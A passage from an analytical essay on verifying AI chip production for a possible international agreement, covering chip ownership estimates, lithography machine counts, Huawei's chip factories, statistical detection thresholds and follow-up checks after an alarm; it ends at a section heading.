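Another approach is to ask who owns the chips that companies have sold. Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

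The last step, from 4.5 million to a million, is a plausible judgement rather than a calculation. The unnamed owners include many smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that have no reason to hide, and a determined investigator could find many of them through company accounts and planning records.

The "traced" 15.7 million is itself an estimate. Epoch AI mostly divided Nvidia's total sales among its largest customers, using analysts' estimates, Nvidia's comments and the customers' capital spending, rather than following individual chips. For example, it gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 and Meta about 13%. These shares can be wrong by a lot. The research firm Omdia estimated Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, while Meta had said it planned to buy about 340,000. The difference for that one company in one year is larger than the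 100,000 chips an analyst would want to find. If an owner secretly passed some of its chips to someone else, the estimate would still attribute them to the original buyer.

The bound is most useful for detecting smuggling and other losses after a sale. If a state had bought 5 million chips through front companies, those chips would be among the 20.2 million. They would be hard to fit into what remains after subtracting the chips held by known owners, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 would fit easily.

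Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100e is almost no help in detecting undeclared production, because it comes mainly from recorded sales. It excludes stock that Nvidia and others have not yet sold, so it did not include the 700,000 H200s. It also excludes designers that Epoch AI does not track, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That could still be as much as 2 million H100e.

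If a factory had made another million H100s and left them out of its records, the total would still be 20.2 million and the number of untraced chips would still be 4.5 million. Investigators could find the owners of all 4.5 million without learning anything about the extra million. The extra chips would affect the parts balance if the memory makers had recorded their sales honestly, but the HBM residual for 2025 would rise only from 10% to about 13%, a change well within the error of the estimate.

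## Thresholds for an undeclared factory or production line

A state that wants 100,000 chips from a secret line has to obtain a whole lithography machine, even if it needs only a tenth of the machine's capacity. That machine is missing from the declared list whether it runs all year or for a month. The detection threshold for equipment is therefore a number of machines, and unlike the thresholds for chips, it doesn't grow with the industry's output. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever their count of a country's machines exceeds the declared number. If the count is too high at most 5% of the time and too low at most 5% of the time, a single undeclared machine would trigger the alarm with at least 95% probability, with a false alarm rate of 5% or less.

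### What one EUV machine can support

An *exposure* is one pass of one wafer through a lithography machine. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, gave a rated speed of 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D, the EUV model then in production, and at least 220 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. An NXE:3600D running nonstop at its rated speed would make 1.4 million exposures a year.

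Real machines make far fewer exposures than their rated speed would allow. They stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, and a pattern that needs more light than the rating assumes takes longer to print. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* put average uptime at about 85% in 2019 for customers who seldom updated their machines, which would still allow 1.2 million exposures a year. Maas and colleagues published lower counts. The best weekly average for any machine was just over 2,900 exposures a day, about 75% of the rated speed, and only 51 machines made more than half a million exposures in 2022. The cumulative totals imply that the fleet, which grew from 127 machines to 181 that year, made about 52 million exposures, or about 340,000 per machine.

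An advanced wafer goes through an EUV machine many times. ASML's chief financial officer expected advanced logic wafers to need an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025 (Dassen 2024, *Business model and capital allocation strategy*). The table assumes 20 exposures per wafer and, as before, 42 working H100-size dies per wafer.

| EUV machine | Exposures per year | Wafers per month | H100-size dies per year |
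|---|---|---|---|
| Average machine in 2022 | 340,000 | 1,400 | 710,000 |
| Busy machine in 2022 | 500,000 | 2,100 | 1.05 million |
| NXE:3600D at its best weekly rate all year | 1.06 million | 4,400 | 2.2 million |
| NXE:3800E at the same share of its rated speed | 1.46 million | 6,100 | 3.1 million |

A busy machine of the older model could therefore support about a million dies a year, ten times the 100,000 target. Meeting the target takes 2,400 wafers and 48,000 exposures, or five weeks of that machine's time. Even at a 30% yield, it would take about twelve weeks.

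These figures are upper limits, because an EUV machine prints only the finest layers. A line also needs older lithography machines for the other layers, equipment to deposit, etch and inspect material, and a source of memory and packaging. The limit also depends on how many EUV exposures the process needs. According to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*, TSMC's 5-nanometre process has at most 14 EUV layers, so the busy machine could support 1.5 million dies. Dassen expected 25 to 30 exposures by 2030, which would cut the figure to 700,000–840,000.

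EUV machines are about as easy to count as industrial equipment can be. ASML is the only maker, and *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists sales of 48 machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. If every owner declared its machines, the total should equal the number ASML has sold minus those scrapped, so even one missing machine would show up as a discrepancy.

Public data are much less useful for locating the machines. Maas and colleagues list the factories that use EUV by town or region, from Hillsboro in Oregon to Taichung in Taiwan, but not how many machines each has. TSMC had 130 in mid-2024 and now "likely controls around 200", according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. A 5% error in that estimate would be ten machines, enough to make about ten million dies a year. The test for a single machine works only if all the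 owners take part or ASML publishes its deliveries by customer.

An exact count of machines would still leave output uncertain. TSMC's EUV fleet grew about tenfold in six years while the number of wafers it processed grew thirtyfold, so each machine processed about three times as many wafers. Some of the gain comes from upgrades to machines already in place. The NXE:3800E launched at 195 wafers an hour, with 220 promised after an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. On a machine that supports a million dies a year, that 13% increase would add 130,000 dies. ASML carried out many such upgrades in 2025 and booked them under service, so they don't appear in the number of machines sold.

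### Older machines and repeated patterning

None of this helps much with China, which has not been able to buy EUV machines. The Dutch government informally agreed with the United States in early 2020 to block their export, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 report by the Washington think tank CSIS. SMIC was nevertheless selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, and TSMC had mass-produced its own without EUV by 2018.

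Both companies used deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV light and can't print the finest patterns in one go, so the factory splits a layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. One EUV layer typically replaces three or four DUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*, an article on that company's EUV machines. The best DUV machines are *immersion* models, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Raaijmakers reports in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that their speed rose from 175 to 275 wafers an hour over about eight years.

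An immersion machine rated at 275 wafers an hour would make 1.2 million exposures a year if it averaged half that speed, which is a guess. Each wafer would need 60 to 80 DUV exposures to replace 20 EUV exposures, so the machine could support 15,000–20,000 wafers a year. At a poor yield of 30%, each wafer would give 18 working dies, for a total of 270,000–360,000. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output implies about 0.38 H100e per processor die. At that rate, one machine could support 100,000–140,000 H100e a year. An older machine rated at 175 wafers an hour could support 65,000–87,000.

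The calculation is rough, and its result could be too high or too low. A 7-nanometre chip has fewer very fine layers than the newest chips, so it should need fewer repeated exposures, but the calculation ignores the ordinary layers, which take up machine time too. It seems safe to say that two or three immersion machines could do the finest printing for 100,000 H100e, and that a cheat would want a few more in case one broke down.

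An outsider would struggle to notice a handful of missing DUV machines. ASML sold 279 of all types in 2025 and 374 in 2024. It also has competitors in this market. Dassen assumed that ASML would have a 90% share for immersion machines in 2030 and 65% for simpler "dry" ones. Nearly all the equipment that makes chips of 10 nanometres and below can also make the older kinds that go into ordinary products, so a machine that secretly prints AI chips could also be used for lawful production. Industry sources told CSIS that factories sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move between these generations.

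Machines are also resold. ASML (2026) reported selling 27 used lithography machines in 2025 and 38 in 2024, and it sold another 17 in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude any machines that chipmakers sold directly to each other.

Sources disagree about whether Chinese buyers keep machines in reserve. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis study of how Chinese companies evade American export controls, says that a buyer can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any factory. Dassen has ruled out stockpiling as an explanation for ASML's falling Chinese sales, saying that "systems that we ship are actually in a chips factory" (Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*). Neither source is neutral, since ASML wants to keep selling to China and SemiAnalysis was arguing for tighter controls.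 Even if Dassen is right, a machine installed in one factory could later be moved to another.

Suppose a country has 300 immersion machines and the analyst's count has a σ of 5%, or 15 machines. The threshold is then 49 machines. Together with the other equipment needed, those 49 machines could support production of around five million H100e a year.

### Sales, customs records and toolmakers' accounts

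ASML publishes China's share of its sales, but the base for that share differs between two news reports. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives it as 33% of total revenue in 2025, or €10.8 billion. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* gives it as 33% of system sales, which exclude service, or €8.1 billion. An analyst would have to check ASML's accounts to see which is right.

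Even China's share of ASML's system sales gives only a rough estimate of how many machines were sold there. ASML's lithography machines sold for roughly €75 million each on average in 2025, and the average for DUV machines alone was lower because EUV machines are more expensive. China's share is rounded to the nearest percentage point, which leaves a range of €245 million in system sales, or more than three machines. The share also doesn't show whether the money bought one immersion machine or several cheaper ones.

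Even ASML has trouble predicting these sales. In July 2025, it expected China to provide around 25% of the year's revenue. The difference between that and the actual 33% is about €2.6 billion, or about 35 machines at the average price. Forecasting sales is harder than counting them, but an analyst who used the forecast to judge whether China was buying too many machines would have raised an alarm over sales made openly.

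Customs records can cover toolmakers that don't break down their sales, if the analyst uses the right country's records. Patel and colleagues describe an etching machine that the American company Lam Research could not lawfully export to China from the United States but could supply from its factory in Malaysia. Two other American toolmakers, Applied Materials and KLA, used Singapore similarly. American export statistics would miss those machines. China's import records should include them, but would not show where a machine went after it cleared customs.

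Machines made and used in China do not cross a border. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, noted that SiCarrier, a previously unknown toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, presented 13 types of equipment at a trade fair in March 2025. Two years earlier, experts had told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could make less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment needed for a 7-nanometre factory. Lithography is still the main gap. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress (Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026)), but he was talking about his own competitors, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. If a Chinese company does produce a good lithography machine, ASML's sales will no longer show how many machines China has.

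Toolmakers' revenue covers more kinds of equipment than lithography, and SemiAnalysis used company reports to estimate what individual buyers spent. Patel and colleagues put foreign equipment purchases by Huawei's network of factories at $7.3 billion in 2024, up 27% on the year before, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. That implies about $13 billion over two years. SemiAnalysis later wrote, in a study of Huawei's chip production, that the company had bought "over $9B" of tools. The figures don't strictly conflict, since the second is a minimum, but the $4 billion gap suggests that even specialists know the total only roughly. Spending is also a poor guide to output here, because Patel and colleagues say that Huawei bought some of the tools to take apart and copy.

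### What a building gives away

A new chip factory is hard to miss because it is a very large building with heavy foundations, its own gas and chemical stores, a big electrical substation and a water treatment plant. Building permits, where a country publishes them, can list the owner, the floor area and the stated purpose. Analysts can date each stage of construction from satellite images.

A factory's stated purpose may be weak evidence of what it makes. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that makes chips from gallium nitride, was building a factory across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the American blacklist. Pengjin could freely import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not. They also found two SMIC factory buildings joined by a bridge, with an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted one building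 but left the other free to import equipment for older kinds of chip. Seeing such a bridge in a satellite image is a good reason to treat the two buildings as one factory, but the image can't show which wafers cross it.

A site's power and water supply limit how much it can produce. Actual output below that limit is hard to estimate from either one, because much of a factory's electricity is used to keep the air clean and the temperature steady, whether or not the machines are busy. The mix of chips is even harder to infer, because phone processors and AI processors take about the same amount of water and power to make.

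Under the earlier assumptions, making 100,000 H100s a year takes 200 wafers a month. A line that small could fit in a corner of a factory built for tens of thousands of wafers a month, and no outside measurement of the building would reveal it. Satellite images are therefore nearly useless for detecting a few extra machines in an old factory, though they can help detect a new one.

### Huawei's network as a test

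Huawei's expansion into chipmaking is the closest thing to a real test of these methods. The company had reasons to hide the work, since the United States had cut it off from foreign chipmakers and tools, and outsiders had reasons to look for it.

Construction at Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen, began in 2022. Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reported that rumours of Huawei's involvement in five chip plants were circulating by 2023. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues published a partial chart of the companies Huawei controls and satellite images of several sites. They thought the network covered materials, equipment, memory and advanced logic. Around the end of that year, Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that Huawei had sent teams of engineers to help other chipmakers. One of these chipmakers, SiEn, had built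 two more plants and was testing 14-nanometre production, and aimed to reach 7 nanometres.

The Financial Times then used Planet Labs satellite images, the latest from April 2025, to show three plants at Guanlan that looked finished. It linked one to Huawei, one to SiCarrier and one to SwaySure, a memory maker. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* says that the newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites for the link to Huawei, which the images did not establish. Huawei denied links to the two start-ups, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

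So outsiders heard of the network about a year after building began, and had names and pictures for the main sites around the time the plants were finished. That would be a decent result for an agreement, because a new factory needs many months after construction to install its machines and raise its yield.

Public sources were much less reliable on what the plants were doing. Accounts of the same Financial Times report disagree on whether Huawei's own plant was running. Heise wrote that Huawei had apparently put it into operation, OODA Loop wrote that Huawei was building a production line, and TecnoAndroid wrote that the site would make 7-nanometre phone and Ascend processors in future. DIGITIMES then cited sources who thought the plant wasn't Huawei's and probably belonged to SwaySure, a memory maker. If they are right, an analyst who relied on the Financial Times would have counted a memory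 plant as a processor plant, overestimating processor production and underestimating memory production.

Sources differ on the number of factories. DIGITIMES listed nine belonging to SiEn, PXW and a third company, PST, and cited satellite analysis by the Korean outlet The Elec that gave SwaySure three more. One of SwaySure's three reportedly uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier, so no import-based estimate would include it. None of these accounts gives a figure for wafers per month. Knowing where the factories were did little to narrow estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025, which still differed fourfold.

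Huawei's network is also an easier test of detection than a treaty violation would be. The plants stood in the open near the company's headquarters, and registered companies ran them. Huawei tried to hide its own role rather than the plants. The sample of known cases is also biased, because it leaves out factories that nobody found.

### Could a secret factory make enough chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They think small covert factories will become feasible as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, but even those would be larger and easier to find than the data centres that used the chips. Monitors would therefore start missing hidden data centres before they started missing hidden factories.

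The argument is convincing for a factory that must match TSMC, because it would need EUV machines, which are easy to count. But a project can reach the total computing power it needs with weaker chips. With dies worth 0.38 H100e and a 30% yield, 100,000 H100e would take about 1,200 wafers a month. That is six times as many as real H100s would need, but only about 1% of the wafers TSMC was processing each month on its 3-nanometre lines in late 2025. The weaker chips would use more electricity for the same work, which China can supply. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS told Nikkei Asia that with enough electricity "you can make it work with larger and less advanced chips".

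Packaging would probably not stop such a project. Sources told Nikkei Asia that the peak capacity of SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company that Huawei had helped, was about a tenth of TSMC's. A tenth of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 would be 3,500–4,000 wafers a month, enough for more than a million H100-size packages a year. Memory looks like the tighter limit, since SwaySure was only exploring HBM at the time and most of Huawei's HBM came from abroad.

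A lack of skill may also limit a secret line. TrendForce reported that some experts doubted Huawei could catch up with established chipmakers because it had only a short history of manufacturing. A secret line would face the same difficulty and have less help.

Machines need parts and servicing too. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if the United States cut off all equipment and service containing American technology, existing Chinese factories would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Chinese toolmakers have since improved. Where the estimate still holds, a cheat who had stockpiled foreign machines would have to keep obtaining parts for them, either from suppliers abroad or by passing them through a declared factory.

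The argument against secret factories also depends on the factory being a separate building. An undeclared line inside a declared site would already have power, water, staff and a lawful reason to buy parts. For a country with hundreds of DUV machines, this seems a much more likely way to make 100,000 H100e than a separate hidden factory. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. That would help, but someone would have to go inside and check that each machine was in its listed location.

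## Combining sources and checking an anomaly

An analyst whose estimate has a 15% error can average it with a second and a third estimate. If one is too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel. Averaging helps less when the estimates are wrong for the same reasons.

### Three estimates are rarely three

Suppose n estimates each have a standard error σ. The square of σ is the *variance*. When errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n errors has a variance of nσ². When errors are related, each pair of estimates adds another 2ρσ². Here ρ is the *correlation*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n². The standard error of the average is therefore:

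σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Three independent estimates with 15% errors have a combined error of 8.7%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is 12.2%, and the three estimates are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that equally correlated experts, however many there are, can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two experts, so adding more estimates soon stops helping.

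The table gives the combined error for estimates with 15% errors, and then the detection threshold for a declared output of 1 million chips (95% detection, 5% false alarms, logarithmic scale).

| Number of estimates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15%; 640,000 | 15%; 640,000 | 15%; 640,000 |
| 3 | 8.7%; 330,000 | 12.2%; 500,000 | 14.0%; 580,000 |
| 10 | 4.7%; 170,000 | 11.1%; 440,000 | 13.6%; 560,000 |
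| No limit | 0%; 0 | 10.6%; 420,000 | 13.4%; 550,000 |

Averaging in a poor estimate can give a worse result than using the better source alone. If one source has a 15% error and another has 35%, their plain average has a 19% error when the errors are independent and 22% when they correlate at 0.5. The analyst would do better to ignore the second source, or at least give it much less weight.

A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic for chip estimates. For two equally good estimates, the correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from a common cause. In the earlier example of two analysts who assume the same wrong yield (a shared error of 15% and separate errors of 8%), ρ is 0.78.

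The parts balance has this problem too. Epoch AI calculates how many logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory stacks Nvidia used from a single estimate of how many chips Nvidia made. If that estimate is 15% too high, so are all three figures for Nvidia's use of parts. Agreement among the three balances is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate counts. Epoch AI also uses TrendForce both as a source for its figure for packaging capacity at the end of 2025 and as one of the outside estimators for checking its memory results.

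Analysts also read one another's estimates. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes how, in networks that exchange estimates, a figure can return to its originator inside someone else's estimate, and anyone who treats it as new evidence becomes overconfident. A news report could easily repeat a bank's guess at a chip price, a research dataset could copy the figure from the report, and the bank could then take the dataset as confirmation. Asking several AI models for estimates is unlikely to solve this. Research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models.

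### Adding up the quarters

Combining estimates from several quarters can help detect hidden production when adding more sources does not. Suppose a factory declares 250,000 chips a quarter and secretly makes 25,000 more, or 100,000 a year. The analyst's quarterly estimates have a random error of 10%, which is also 25,000 chips. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test of one quarter would catch the factory 26% of the time. Over eight quarters, the hidden chips add up to 200,000, but the random errors partly cancel, so their total is typically 71,000 (25,000 times the square root of 8). A test of the two-year total would catch the factory 88% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

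A constant bias accumulates instead of cancelling out. If the analyst's price assumption makes every quarterly estimate 25,000 chips too high, a factory that has hidden nothing will appear to have hidden 200,000 chips after two years. If every estimate is 25,000 too low, the bias will conceal the whole diversion. An analyst who suspects a lasting error of unknown direction, typically 5%, has to raise the alarm level to allow for it. The chance of catching the factory after eight quarters then falls from 88% to about 50%, and it never exceeds 64% however long the analyst waits.

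Nuclear accounting shows how large this effect can be. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, modelled a reprocessing plant with 60 stocktakings, each covering five days of operation. The standard error of a single balance was 4 kilograms of plutonium. If errors had been independent between balances, the total would have had a standard error of about 31 kilograms. But the model assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments, so the same errors recurred throughout. A loss of 50 kilograms, spread in the way that is hardest to detect, set off the best alarm only 9% of the time, compared with about 94% for a loss of 500 kilograms. These rates imply a standard error of about 154 kilograms for the total, five times what independent errors would give.

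When the same 50 kilograms disappeared in two short bursts, one of the tests caught it more than 99% of the time. More frequent balances help detect sudden losses like this, but not slow ones. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) note in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* that less frequent balances give a better chance of detecting a slow loss. Monthly revenue figures would likewise let a chip analyst notice a sudden diversion sooner, but would do little to help detect a steady one.

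### A cumulative-sum test

Waiting two years to test a total gives a cheat two years. A *cumulative-sum test*, which factories have long used for quality control, keeps a running score and can raise an alarm in any quarter. The analyst divides each quarter's gap by σ to get z, and updates the score S as follows:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The allowance k stops small random gaps from building up. It is usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect, according to the documentation for JMP, a statistics program. For a diversion of one σ per quarter, k is 0.5. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen limit, h. With h set at 3 and no bias, an honest factory would set off a false alarm about once every 30 years on average. A steady diversion of one σ per quarter would set off the alarm after about six quarters.

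In this invented example, σ is 25,000 chips and the factory starts hiding 25,000 a quarter in the third quarter.

| Quarter | Hidden chips | Gap the analyst sees | z | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10,000 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
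| 5 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 25,000 | 35,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 1.2 | 2.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 3.5: alarm |

None of these gaps would have triggered a single-quarter alarm at the 5% level, which requires a gap of about 41,000 chips. The cumulative test does detect the pattern, but by then the factory has hidden 150,000 chips. An honest factory would produce the same pattern if the analyst's estimates became 25,000 chips too high in the third quarter, for instance because of an unreported price rise.

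### Growth works against the analyst

The example assumes that lawful output stays the same for two years, but AI chip production is growing very quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Quarterly chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In October, Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

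If the percentage error stays constant, a threshold of 640,000 chips rises to 1.6 million after a year of 2.5-fold growth, or to 2.1 million at the older growth rate. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That increase was ten times the 100,000 H100e that an analyst would hope to find.

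Growth also removes most of the benefit of waiting. Suppose the factory in the example increased its declared output 2.5-fold a year and kept hiding 25,000 chips a quarter. The diversion would equal one σ in its first quarter but only 0.4σ a year later, because σ would grow to 62,500 chips. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the score would tend to fall even though the diversion continued. An analyst could do better by giving more weight to the earlier, more accurate quarters, but eight quarters of data would still provide less evidence than three quarters of data from a factory with constant output.

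A cap on annual output, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow, would stop the threshold from rising. Without a cap, analysts would have to more than halve their percentage error every year to keep the threshold where it is.

### When the declarant has read the estimates

The analysis so far has assumed that a cheating factory doesn't know what the analyst will estimate, but it can read any estimate that is made public. Suppose analysts publish an estimate of 290,000 chips for a quarter, and everyone knows that the alarm goes off if the declared output is at least 41,000 below the estimate. The factory can then declare anything above 249,000 without setting off the alarm, whatever it really made.

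The test is much weaker if the factory knows the estimate. A factory that hides 41,000 chips without knowing the estimate has an even chance of setting off the alarm. If it knows the estimate, it can hide more chips when the estimate is too low and fewer when it is too high. It can then hide 41,000 on average with no added risk, because the alarm goes off only when the estimate is so high that even an honest declaration would trigger it.

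Cumulative tests reduce the number of chips an informed cheat could hide. If the analyst tests every quarter separately, the cheat could hide about 329,000 chips in eight quarters. If the analyst uses the cumulative-sum test, the cheat also has to keep that score below 3 and could hide about 175,000. With a single test of the two-year total, the cheat could hide about 116,000, but the analyst would have no result until the two years were over. These figures assume no growth and no bias. They fit a result reported by Avenhaus and colleagues that the best test against someone who chooses the hardest pattern of losses to detect uses only the overall total.

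The agreement could also require declarations before the estimates come out. Epoch AI published its TPU figures for the third quarter on November 4, five weeks after the quarter ended, so a declaration due within a month would have come first. A government could still predict the estimate fairly well if it knew its own companies' results and the analysts had published their method. The analysts could leave a sealed copy of their method and price assumptions with a third party and open it after the declaration. This would keep the declarant from seeing the method in advance and the analysts from changing it afterwards to fit the declaration.

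### Why physical evidence is worth more

Another financial estimate may add almost nothing to a cheat's risk of being caught. Revenue, inventory and component purchases all come from company books, so a consistent set of false entries could make several estimates match a false declaration. Physical evidence is harder to falsify, since understating production doesn't change the size of a building or its power supply. Commercial archives also keep satellite images from past months, which the declarant can't revise.

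A physical estimate's errors have different causes from those of the financial estimates, so it improves the average more than another financial estimate would. Adding a fourth financial estimate with a 15% error to the three that correlate at 0.5 would reduce the combined error only from 12.2% to 11.9%. Adding an independent physical estimate with a 30% error instead, properly weighted, would reduce it to 11.3%. Both results are still far above the 3% error needed to find 100,000 chips in a million.

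Coverage of physical sites is improving. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But it counts chips where companies use them, not where they are made. It can therefore reveal a false production declaration only if the known sites hold more chips than the declared output allows, and a cheat would more likely put the hidden chips at sites it doesn't cover. Physical estimates can also be badly wrong, as the Trainium2 case showed.

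Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks on how states use AI chips, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They would use satellite images and open-source information only to supplement these layers, because they consider public sources less robust. They want several layers because a second check is most useful when it would not fail along with the first, which is also the reasoning behind the correlation formula.

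### From an alarm to an explanation

After an alarm, the analyst should test the innocent explanations before alleging a violation. There is no standard order for testing them for chips. Even for plutonium, Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that there was no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm. A sensible order starts with the explanations that are most common and that documents can settle soonest.

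| Check | Public document that could settle it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and stock | The chip designer's next quarterly accounts | About three months after the previous ones |
| Price and product mix | Comments with quarterly results; South Korean customs data for HBM | Weeks after the quarter; less than four weeks after the month |
| Yield | Profit margins and write-offs in quarterly accounts, which give only indirect evidence | Weeks after the quarter, if at all |
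| Untracked customers | Those customers' annual reports and product announcements | Up to a year or more |
| Unused capacity | Suppliers' comments with quarterly results; trade-press capacity figures | Weeks after the quarter; often only at year-end |
| Violation | No single document; satellite images may support the case | Days, for a new image in clear weather |

**Timing and stock.** With an eight-week delay between packaging and sale, and sales growing 2.5-fold a year, factories use about 17% more memory and packaging in a quarter than went into the chips sold in that quarter. The delay is uncertain. Epoch AI gives the lag for logic wafers as twelve weeks in its FAQ and ten in its methodology, a difference that would change a quarter's estimated wafer use by about 3%.

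A gap caused by timing should reverse. If a company explains 50,000 missing chips as unsold stock, its inventory should rise by what they cost to make, and it should later sell more chips than it produces. If it explains a gap of that size the same way in each of four quarters, it should hold 200,000 unsold chips. Accounts don't always allow this check. AMD's finished goods doubled in 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, but Epoch AI can only narrow AI chips' share of AMD's inventory to between 15% and 70%. Google and Amazon leave finished chips with their manufacturing partners until delivery, so their balance sheets don't show them.

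**Price and product mix.** The total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65%, because Google was moving to more powerful models. An analyst who saw the computing power double and assumed the mix of models hadn't changed would have overestimated the number of chips by 21%. Even specialists can be very uncertain about the mix. Epoch AI's 90% interval for shipments of one older TPU model in the first quarter of 2026 runs from 29,000 to 229,000. If the value of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exports rises while their weight stays the same, the likely cause is a higher price or a more expensive product.

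**Yield.** If the analyst assumes that 70% of dies work when only 60% do, the estimate will be 17% too high. A new process often has a poor yield at first, as Nvidia's packaging for Blackwell did until a design change fixed it by late 2024. Poor yield raises the cost of each working chip, so the company's profit margin should fall, but a price cut would also lower the margin. Poor yield is the least satisfactory of the innocent explanations because a company hiding production could claim it too.

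**Untracked customers.** This check applies when parts are missing. Epoch AI does not track some chip designers, including Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova and the Chinese companies. An analyst would have reached this check with the unexplained HBM of late 2024, which Chinese stockpiling probably explains. The analyst may have to wait for a customer's annual report, and a private company may never publish one. Under an agreement, a declaration from the customer would be quicker.

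The missing parts may never have been made, because the supplier left some of its capacity unused. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said that CoWoS packaging was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, yet Epoch AI could not attribute all of that capacity to the four big designers. The older type of packaging may have had spare capacity while the newer type was full. Epoch AI cites industry reports of stock building up in the older type in mid-2025, which supports this explanation.

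The analyst should subtract from the gap only the chips that the documents account for, then test the remainder again. Suppose σ is 100,000 chips, the alarm level is 164,000 and the gap is 200,000. If the accounts show 120,000 chips in stock, the remaining 80,000 are too few to set off the alarm. This does not prove the declaration true, so the analyst should keep the 80,000 in the running score. If the documents account for only 20,000, the remaining 180,000 still exceed the alarm level, and the analyst has good reason to ask for an inspection.

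The whole sequence could take a year if it depends on an annual report, and a hidden cluster could finish several large training runs in that time. The analyst should ask the declarant to explain the gap as soon as the alarm goes off, and run the checks while waiting for an answer.

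## How hidden chips have been exposed so far

No agreement yet requires chipmakers to declare their output, so nobody has caught one giving a false figure. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some people and companies have hidden large numbers of chips to evade the rules. The known cases give a rough idea of how hidden chips are discovered.

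### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

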